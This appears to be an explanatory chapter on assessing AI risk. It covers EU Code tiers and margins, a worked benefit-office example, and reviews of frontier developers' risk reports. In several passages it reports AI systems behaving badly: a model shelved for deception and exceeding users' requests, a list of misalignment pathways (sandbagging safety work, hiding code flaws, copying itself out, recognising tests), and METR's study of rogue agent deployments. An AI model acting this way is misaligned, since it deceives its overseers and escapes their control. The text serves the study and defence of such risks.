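Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) have to set criteria for judging whether each systemic risk they identify is acceptable. For the four risks that the Code names, these criteria must include tiers. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though developers may also include its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise, a much more capable successor would fall into the same tier.

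The developer must also describe the mitigations that each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached. This gives it time to build the mitigations before it needs them.

When the developer compares a model with the criteria, it adds a safety margin because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may not have shown its full abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when 40% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help, and testers measure 33%. If better prompting could add 5 points and new software tools another 4, the developer should treat the model as if it had scored 42% and apply the safeguards for that tier.

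The developer may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. This applies to developing and using the model as well as to releasing it. If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer has to:

1. withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary
2. add safety or security mitigations
3. identify the risks again, analyse them again and make a new decision

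The developer starts again from identification because a mitigation can create new problems. For example, Samwald and colleagues mention that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make future bad behaviour harder to detect.

The Code asks for "appropriate" tiers and margins but doesn't specify where a tier should begin or how large a margin should be. A developer could therefore choose a lenient tier and still follow every step. The main protection is that the developer has to justify its criteria to the EU's AI Office, with details of the margin, so a lot depends on whether officials there know enough to reject a bad justification.

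### The Oxford recommendations

Caputo and colleagues, who published their memo in June 2025 when the Code was still a draft, are more specific about how to choose tiers and margins. They would define tiers by the probability and size of the harm where possible. If those numbers would be too uncertain, they would use scenarios instead, and they would use capabilities only if neither approach works. If tiers are based on scenarios, the full scenario would mark the top tier and its early signs would mark the lower ones.

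They think cybersecurity is a good place to start using numbers, because organisations already report attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. But much work remains even in cybersecurity. The SaferAI study of cyberattacks, published later that year, had enough human experts for only one of its nine scenarios.

They recommend a larger margin where measurements are less exact, and an even larger one in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more harm. Developers should also need stronger evidence to shrink a margin in those tiers. Classification should begin with a forecast before training, so that a company can protect a dangerous model from theft during training. It should continue after release.

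The memo leaves open whether companies should choose their own mitigations or regulators should prescribe them for each tier. Prescribing them may be better while little is known about what works, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against safety. Some models may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever the developer does, because attackers can remove or bypass the safeguards.

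Caputo and colleagues think that decisions about acceptable risk should eventually take benefits into account, but that nobody can yet compare benefits with risks well. A model's contribution to curing a disease, for instance, is very hard to predict. For now, they would concentrate on harm.

These proposals came from a meeting, and the memo doesn't test whether companies that use such tiers make better decisions. Several people who wrote it, including Murray, Papadatos and Wisakanto, also helped develop the quantitative methods described earlier, so their preference for numbers isn't surprising.

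### The benefit office decides

The original plan fails the office's criterion because the estimate of 24 households is above the limit of 20. The office therefore considers having a second reviewer check each refusal of a claim with irregular income. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors that the first caseworker missed, the estimate falls to about 10.

| Plan | Middle estimate | Top of the range | Decision |
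|---|---|---|---|
| Model and one caseworker | 24 | 112 | Fails |
| With a second reviewer | About 10 | About 45 | Fails |
| With a second reviewer, after a pilot shows an error rate of at most 3% | 10 or fewer | About 17 | Passes |

The second row shows why it helps to set a criterion early. Without one, the office would probably have launched the system because 10 is half of 20. The criterion rules out a launch because the model might still misread 8% of the claims and caseworkers might still miss 70% of the mistakes.

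The office should also have defined "the top of the range" beforehand. The 45 comes from setting both rates at their highest values, while the simulation described earlier would put the top at about 28. The plan fails either way, but in a closer case the project team could have picked the method that gave the answer it wanted.

More reviewers would lower the figure further, but it would cost less to find out how often the model is wrong. In the pilot, the model drafts decisions on 500 claims with irregular income while caseworkers decide them in the usual way, so the drafts don't affect any claimant. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than 3%, the office would have to find no more than 8 wrongful refusals in the drafts. Fifteen, which is 3% of the sample, would be too many because the top of the range would still be 28.

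If the pilot succeeds, the top of the range becomes 4,000 × 3% × 70% × 40% × 50%, or about 17 households, and the system passes.

It passes only narrowly, and the result also depends on the second reviewer. If the reviewer caught 50% of the missed errors instead of 60%, the top of the range would be 21. The office therefore has to measure the reviewer's catch rate on errors that a caseworker has already missed, which will tend to be the difficult ones. The criterion also counts every household equally, so the office needs a separate limit on evictions.

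### A test result that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and the other about reporting what it had done.

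Those results are a comparison with the developer's own previous model, which turned out to be a demanding baseline. They also measured the model's tendencies rather than its abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with restrictions even though it had crossed the company's highest threshold for cyber capabilities, but kept GPT-6.1 Astra internal because of how it behaved.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a more general procedure that divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may pause training or withhold the release. An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the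 OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release is good evidence that a test result can stop a commercially important launch. But it is one decision, made while OpenAI was under close scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Outsiders also can't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it before running the tests.

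### Who may accept a risk for other people?

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision, because a company that can withhold a dangerous model on its own authority can also release one. Caputo and colleagues likewise want governments and public deliberation to settle how much risk society accepts. They add that competition pressures companies to cut corners, especially with the most capable models.

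Companies have much of the expertise and know their models best, which is mainly a reason to let them estimate the risk. A developer may know better than anyone that a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but that knowledge doesn't give it any special right to decide that other people should live with that risk. OpenAI itself now proposes common safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026).

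The benefit office has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it saves staff time while claimants bear most of the risk. It can't say that claimants consented to the risk, because they have no other benefit office to apply to, whereas someone who distrusts an airline can take the train. Nor does the fact that people keep applying show that they accept the risk, since they would apply however bad the system was.

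It would be better for elected officials to set the criterion after hearing from claimants, and for a senior official outside the project to decide whether the system meets it. Claimants could say, for instance, whether they would accept a slightly higher risk of a wrongful refusal in return for decisions four weeks sooner. They might well say yes, because a late decision can also leave a household unable to pay its rent. The office should ask claimants with irregular incomes separately, because they carry most of the risk and might answer differently.

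### Can benefits outweigh a violation of rights?

A system can meet a criterion based only on totals and still treat some people unfairly. In the earlier scoping example, wrongful refusals fell from 120 to 40 a year but quadrupled among shift workers. Weighing benefits against harms would favour the new system. A shift worker could object that a benefit to other claimants doesn't justify wrongly refusing more shift workers.

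Many people would say that rights exist to prevent this kind of exchange. Damage to fundamental rights is also hard to quantify. Caputo and colleagues describe it as a risk that seems inherently qualitative, so scoring it could give the false impression that unfairness can be converted into dollars.

But a complete ban on trade-offs would go too far, because caseworkers also refuse some people wrongly. If no wrongful refusal could ever be justified, the office would have to stop deciding claims. European law allows some trade-offs. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, governments may limit most rights if a law provides for it and the limit is necessary and proportionate, but they may not take away the essence of a right.

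The office could follow this by using two sets of criteria. It would weigh the number of errors, the delays and the costs against one another. Separately, it would set conditions that the system must meet regardless of any savings. The system must not make wrongful refusals more common in any protected or vulnerable group, and everyone it refuses must get an explanation and a prompt appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. The office would then reject the system that makes 40 wrongful refusals, or send shift workers' claims to caseworkers and repeat the assessment for the new plan.

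## What should the written assessment contain?

Some people who depend on the written assessment probably took no part in carrying it out. An official uses it to decide whether the benefit office may launch its drafting system, and an adviser at a claimants' group reads it after a household loses money.

The official needs to know which system and claims the approval would cover, who could be hurt and how badly, how that compares with the old procedure, and whether the result meets the office's criterion. They also need to know how the office could return to the old procedure if the system went wrong.

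The adviser is looking for weak points, so they need to see where each number came from, what the assessors assumed and left out, and who is responsible. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) argues that regulators, worker representatives and affected communities need enough information to test whether safeguards work in practice. If the assessment says that caseworkers miss 40% of the wrong drafts, the adviser can ask how the office got that figure, but they can do little with a statement that caseworkers check every draft.

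### Four sets of contents

Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office before releasing a model, and Samwald and colleagues list its required contents. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists the six items that the benefit office would have to cover from December 2027. ISO/IEC 42005 is voluntary guidance. CMS summarises it, and its headings appear in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025). The six activities that GAO used to audit American agencies are the shortest set and make a reasonable minimum.

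Some of these documents are called risk assessments and others impact assessments. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) uses the two terms interchangeably.

| Content | Code's Model Report | Article 27 | ISO/IEC 42005 | GAO's six activities | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system and its uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four |
| Specific risks or harms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four |
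| Mitigations | Yes, with their limitations | Human oversight, and what to do if harm occurs | Yes | Yes | All four |
| Likelihood and severity | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes | Three |
| Assumptions or uncertainties | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes | Three |
| Evidence | All relevant test results | The supplier's information | No separate heading | Sources of information | Three, in different forms |
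| Groups of people affected | No separate item | Yes | Yes | No | Two |
| Owners | In a separate document | Internal governance arrangements | Yes, as part of the process | No | Three, in different forms |
| Updates | After certain events, and every six months for some models | When the facts change | Yes | No | Three |
| Each mitigation matched to a risk | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only GAO in full |
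| Reasons for proceeding | Yes | No | Sign-off, but no heading for reasons | No | Only the Code in full |
| Conditions under which those reasons fail | Yes | No | No separate heading | No | Only the Code |
| Random samples from tests | Yes | No | No separate heading | No | Only the Code |
| Complaint arrangements | No | Yes | No separate heading | No | Only Article 27 |
| Benefits | No | No | Yes | No | Only ISO/IEC 42005 |

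All four call for a description of the system, its risks and some mitigations. A document with only those three things would be a hazard list with mitigations added, much like the 17 assessments that GAO found incomplete.

Article 27 doesn't meet GAO's minimum because it doesn't mention likelihood. A careful office could infer the need to estimate likelihood from the Act's definition of risk, but another could complete all six items without estimating anything. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that Article 27 implements the assessment of effects on rights only indirectly.

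The AI Office must provide a questionnaire for these assessments, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft. The form's wording will matter a lot, as the template did for the American agencies.

An office can add the missing estimates itself. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method to EU-funded researchers, though it isn't official EU guidance. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and doesn't average the results, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). Good protection of claimants' privacy therefore can't offset discrimination against shift workers.

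The law allows the office to copy from its data protection assessment, but the office should also be careful when doing so. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* finds that, in practice, data protection assessments barely address other rights.

The Code is the most demanding of the four, but Samwald and colleagues still let a developer meet its requirement for estimates with a one-word qualitative score such as "moderate", as long as the method is at least state of the art.

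### What assessments tend to leave out

If an assumption isn't written down, managers can break it without knowing. The benefit office's estimate assumes that caseworkers spend ten minutes on each draft. A new manager who cuts that to five would have no reason to suspect that the estimate no longer applies. According to GAO, one of the American assessments described its purpose, scope and approach but not its sources or constraints.

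Readers also need the evidence for each estimate, because otherwise they can't tell a measured error rate of 3% from a guess of 3%. The office could mark every figure as measured, estimated by experts or assumed. A critic with little time would then know to check the assumed figures first.

Matching each mitigation to a risk lets readers see which risks are uncovered. A list of mitigations at the end of a document can look thorough and still leave gaps. For example, the office might list accuracy tests, staff training and software that removes hidden text, but none of these helps a wrongly refused claimant who never appeals. Matching also lets readers see how a budget cut would change a risk. Removing the second reviewer, for instance, would raise the arrears estimate from about 10 households a year to 24.

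The document also needs the reasons for proceeding, because an estimate alone doesn't explain the decision. Without written reasons, nobody can tell afterwards whether a bad outcome came from carelessness or bad luck. In the Code, the reasons include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margin, and an account of how the developer made the decision, including any influence from outsiders. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

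The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Like setting a risk criterion early, this makes it harder to explain away bad results after launch.

Owners are easy to omit because everyone on the project knows who does what. But if the document names only "the project team", each member can assume that somebody else is watching the error rate. The Code puts this information in the developer's general safety framework, so someone who reads only the Model Report won't find it. The Code divides responsibility for risk into overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this division because this part of the commitment most needs clarification.

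Under the arrangement the Code presumes sufficient, the executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. The benefit office could apply the same rule by having the head of claims manage the arrears risk and an internal auditor check the figures.

Finally, the document needs a review date. Under Article 27, the office updates its assessment when it considers that something has changed, so somebody has to notice the change. The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard lists changes that should make an organisation consider reassessment, such as new users, data or laws, and advises reassessing before making the change. A scheduled review is still needed because caseworkers may check drafts a little less carefully each month without any single event to trigger a review. When developers update a Model Report, they also add a version number, a date and a log of what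 changed and why, so a critic can check whether they have removed an inconvenient estimate.

### Five random samples

The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test of a model. A sample might be a question and its answer, or the record of every step an AI agent took. The developer must also include any record that materially affects how it understands a risk.

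Suppose a report gives a model a score of 12% on a hacking test. A reader who checks sample attempts might find that the test software crashed halfway through two of them, that the model refused to try in a third, and that the grader rejected a correct answer in a fourth because of its format. The score could then be far below what the model can do. Samples can also show that the tasks were easier than the report describes.

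Five samples are enough to find common faults but not to reliably find rare ones. If a fault affects half of the attempts, the chance that at least one of five samples contains it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. For a fault in 5% of attempts, the chance is only 23%, and a reader would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

The AI Office can ask for more samples. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Outside critics get less information, because developers publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

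The benefit office could attach five randomly chosen payslips from its pilot, with names removed, along with the model's drafts and the correct decisions. Most claimants send photographs, so if all five payslips were clean digital files, the measured error rate would be a poor guide to the error rate on real claims. Someone outside the project should choose the payslips, because readers can't tell from five examples whether the choice was random.

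### One complete entry

Here is how the office might record the arrears risk before its pilot:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The model misreads irregular income and drafts a refusal. The caseworker signs it, and the household falls behind on rent before anyone corrects the mistake. |
| People affected | Households behind 4,000 of the 40,000 yearly claims, especially shift workers without savings |
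| Baseline | 20 households a year (4,000 claims × 1% wrongly refused × 50% not corrected in time) |
| Estimate before mitigation | 24 households a year (4,000 × 3% model errors × 40% missed by caseworkers × 50% not corrected in time), with a range of 4 to 112 |
| Severity | Of 24 households, about 20 catch up within two months, 3 stay in debt for a year and 1 loses its home |
| Evidence | The assessors estimated all the rates. The pilot will measure the model's error rate. |
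| Assumptions | Caseworkers spend ten minutes on each draft. The office corrects the same share of mistakes in time under both procedures. |
| Mitigation for this risk | A second reviewer checks every refusal of a claim with irregular income and catches 60% of the mistakes that the caseworker missed |
| Residual risk | About 10 households a year, and about 45 at the top of the range |
| Criterion | No more households in arrears than under the old procedure, even at the top of the range |
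| Decision and reasons | Do not launch yet, because 45 is more than 20. Launch if the pilot finds at most 8 wrongful refusals in 500 claims, because the top of the range would then be about 17. |
| The reasons fail if | The second reviewer catches less than 53% of the missed mistakes, the old procedure's error rate was below 0.84%, the supplier changes the model, or the government changes how it counts income |
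| Owners | The head of claims manages the risk, and the head of internal audit checks the figures (give both names) |
| Way back | Caseworkers write all decisions on irregular income themselves |
| Review | 30 June 2027, and before any change to the model |
| Unresolved | The office has not yet set a separate limit on evictions |

After a successful pilot, the top of the range without a second reviewer would be 4,000 × 3% × 70% × 50%, or 42 households. To bring that down to 20, the reviewer has to prevent 22 of the 42 cases, which is just over 52%, rounded up to 53%.

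Working out the failure conditions also exposes a weakness in the office's plan. The pilot would measure the model's errors, but it would not test the assumption behind the limit of 20 households, which is that caseworkers used to refuse 1% of these claims wrongly. If the true figure was 0.8%, the limit would be 16, and a system whose range went up to 17 would fail even after a successful pilot.

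Specialists could check the 1% by deciding last year's claims again, but they would need to redo thousands to distinguish it reliably from 0.8%. Adding emergency payments for refused households might be cheaper, and it would lower the top of the range, leaving more room for error.

### Risk register or safety case?

The entry above could be one row of a risk register, a table that records each risk with its estimate, mitigations, owner and status. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Murray and colleagues contrast its logic with that of a risk scenario, which follows events in the order they happen. A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true.

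For the benefit office, the main claim might be that the new system puts no more households into arrears than the old procedure did. It would rest on four others:

1. The assessors have found all the important ways in which the system could cause arrears.
2. Together, these cause arrears for no more than 20 households a year, even at the top of the range.
3. The test claims resemble real ones.
4. The office will notice if the results get worse.

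A register has no natural place for the first two claims. Each row can look acceptable even when the total is not. If misread irregular income put up to 17 households into arrears, and misread foreign-language payslips up to 5 others, each row would be below the limit of 20, but the total could reach 22. The register also can't show that a row is missing. In a safety case, the office would have to defend the first claim, perhaps by comparing the hazards that two separate teams found.

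High confidence in the main claim of a safety case requires extremely high confidence in each of the smaller ones, as Murray and colleagues note. If the four claims were independent and the office was 95% sure of each, it would be only 81% sure of all four. To be 95% sure of all four, it would need to be nearly 99% sure of each. The claims may not be independent, because one badly chosen set of test payslips could undermine several of them. The team also begins with the conclusion it wants to reach, so somebody outside the team should try to disprove that conclusion.

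A register suits an organisation with many separate risks that staff manage from week to week. It is easy to update, and a new employee can quickly find who owns a risk. A safety case is better suited to a single decision, such as whether to release a frontier model, where the system's failure could be severe or irreversible. The benefit office could keep a register and attach a page arguing that the total risk is acceptable.

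A frontier developer probably needs both approaches. Murray and colleagues consider them complementary because risk scenarios and estimates can serve as evidence in a safety case. The Code's Model Report partly combines the two by including a justification for accepting the risks and detailed documentation of each risk.

### How to tell an assessment from a list

Anyone can put a hazard list into the format of a risk register:

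| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Mitigation | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on AI | Medium | High | Human oversight and training | Project team | Ongoing |

Every column has something in it, but the official still couldn't use this row to decide anything. A reader can test an entry like this one with a few questions:

- Would the entry be equally true of a different system? This row would fit a hospital, a bank or the office canteen.
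- Who gets hurt, and what happens between the system's output and the harm?
- What does the likelihood count, over what period, and where did the figure come from? "Medium" could mean 2 households a year or 200.
- How much harm would there be without the system?
- How much does each mitigation reduce this particular risk, and has anyone measured it?
- What did the assessors leave out, and why?
- Which result would make the organisation stop, who would see it first, and when will they next look?
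- Did the assessment change anything? The benefit office added a second reviewer and postponed its launch. If a long assessment of a new system left the plan exactly as it was, the reader should ask whether anyone was free to change it.

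## How well have published assessments of frontier AI held up?

The benefit office could check its estimate after a year by counting the households in arrears. A frontier developer that rates the risk of a catastrophe as "very low" cannot check its rating this way, because catastrophes are too rare to count.

Published assessments have faced other tests, though. Outside reviewers have examined their arguments, sometimes with access to private data. Developers have found that some of their own assumptions were false. In July 2026, AI agents caused a serious security incident, which readers can compare with what assessors had written beforehand.

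### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one for internal use only. Anthropic considers three main sources of catastrophe: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development (R&D), and chemical or biological weapons.

Its argument about misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output, isn't an honest mistake, and would strike a reasonable person who fully understood it as unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model.

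Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic examines. For example, a model might quietly do poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code for later models to use, copy itself outside the company, or interfere with decisions in a major government.

Anthropic divides the risk into three parts:

- known misalignment
- unknown, severe misalignment that is "pervasive", so it appears across many situations and should show up in training or tests
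- unknown, severe misalignment that is "context-dependent", so it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss

For each part, the risk is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Eight numbered claims then address these quantities:

| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning harm without revealing it in their written reasoning |
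| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment |
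| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that somebody builds in deliberately is low |

Anthropic concludes that these claims would support a rating of "very low", but it chooses "low" because it has become less certain.

This is a safety case, although it isn't called one. Its claims depend on one another, which is a weakness safety cases tend to have. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 were false, many of the others would fail too.

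Anthropic's wording is also loose enough that two readers could agree with its claims and still estimate very different risks. If one reader takes "very unlikely" in Claim 3 to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" in Claim 6 to mean 60%, the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and the safeguards don't contain it is 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. If the other takes them to mean 5% and 50%, the chance is 2.5%, about six times as high.

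Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims, including the first, but rejects Claim 6. If a model were misaligned across many situations without anyone noticing, Anthropic would have badly misunderstood its own model, and its safeguards would probably be failing too. In the example above, reducing the safeguards' chance of working from 60% to 10% raises the result from 0.4% to 0.9%. The benefit office had the same problem when the payslips that confused the model also confused the caseworkers.

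Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 7. He argues that a developer that designs its safeguards around eight pathways will do well against those eight, but that this is poor evidence of how it would do against a ninth. His objection seems right, and it is hard to see how any developer could fully answer it. Anthropic could at least ask people who haven't seen its list to write their own, then check whether its argument covers the pathways they add.

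### What Anthropic admits, and what it had missed

Anthropic lists four limitations of the misalignment assessment. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. They may recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

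All four would make the true risk higher than the estimate. If assessors can think of many reasons their estimate might be too low and none it might be too high, they should usually raise it. Anthropic did this to some extent when it went from "very low" to "low", but nobody can tell whether the change was large enough because the estimates are words rather than numbers.

Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment. Mowshowitz notes Claude's fair objection that a developer who knows how it will measure alignment may end up training the model to do well on that measurement. But Claude is a poor choice of independent reviewer, since a misaligned model might not reliably judge an argument that it is aligned.

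The August report also corrected Anthropic's previous assessment, which the company published in February before it knew about a gap in its safeguards against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic has since raised its February estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

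No catastrophe followed, so readers could not have learned of the mistake from the outcome. They know about it because Anthropic disclosed it. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, now thinks they are valuable, partly because Anthropic discloses embarrassing facts it could have kept private.

### The right answer with the wrong support

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In the automated R&D section of its February assessment, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) published its review of that section in May, and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

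Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on this evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

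An assessment like this gives little reason to trust the next one, because the method might produce the same reassuring answer when the risk is high. METR also warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before it could do all of the work. Six months later, the two organisations were trying to work out how much AI had already sped up that research.

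### The October and November reviews

METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different access for each. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) examines the argument set out above. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight".

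Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. This is mildly reassuring about that review, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would use a veto in general, because the public would never see a review that Anthropic had blocked.

Reviewers who read only the developer's report can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have to take the facts on trust. Someone who reviewed the February report this way could not have discovered the gap in the safeguards.

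Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, roughly the point at which AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

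*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording. In August, the company told the public that AI had sped up its work considerably but had "not yet" doubled the pace. In the private report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

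The public statement may have been literally true, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered more than the central estimate. The benefit office avoided this by applying its limit to the top of the estimated range. Under a rule like that, an estimate just below two would have counted as crossing the threshold in August, because there was a plausible chance that the true value was above two.

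### How fast, and who can check?

METR tried to measure the speed-up itself in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

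Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main calculations. They use Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
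| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its original level. That is one reason people could look at the same data and disagree about whether AI had doubled the pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

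On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones, so this was a legitimate reason. Still, Anthropic's public message changed from "not yet" to "met" in under three months. At double the old pace, that is enough time for almost six months of progress at the earlier rate.

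Anthropic had also changed its definition of the threshold since February. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable, and expects developers to adjust a threshold whenever they cross it in a way that seems harmless. A threshold that is changed as the model approaches it gives little warning, so someone outside the company should approve any change, as with the benefit office's criterion.

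METR could publish its overall conclusions about the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing methods for faster AI development could increase the risk that METR was studying. It also matches Anthropic's commercial interests. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

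METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the public argument is missing evidence, but not what that evidence is. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full version. The public still wouldn't see the missing evidence, but somebody other than Anthropic and its chosen reviewer would have checked it.

### Four companies in one assessment

Earlier in the year, METR had done its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. Its Frontier Risk Report covers the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how staff used and monitored them.

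METR wanted to know whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", which means a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful things could the agents do?
- **Motive:** might they try?
- **Opportunity:** could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards?

METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one robust enough to survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

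Anthropic had a veto in October, but the companies in this pilot couldn't veto the published report. METR disclosed several other limits on its independence. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without the public finding out. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.

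Companies could leave the process without this being made public, which could have made the results look better than they should. A company that received a worrying draft had more reason to leave, and outsiders who see four published names can't tell whether a fifth company took part.

METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but METR depends on good relations with the companies and acknowledges that this affected its judgement about details such as which redactions to challenge. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these pressures makes those conclusions easier to believe.

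### What developers promise in writing

Risk reports are still fairly new, but many developers have a safety framework, a policy for how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, a team from SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The team used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

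The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The team also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had for each criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
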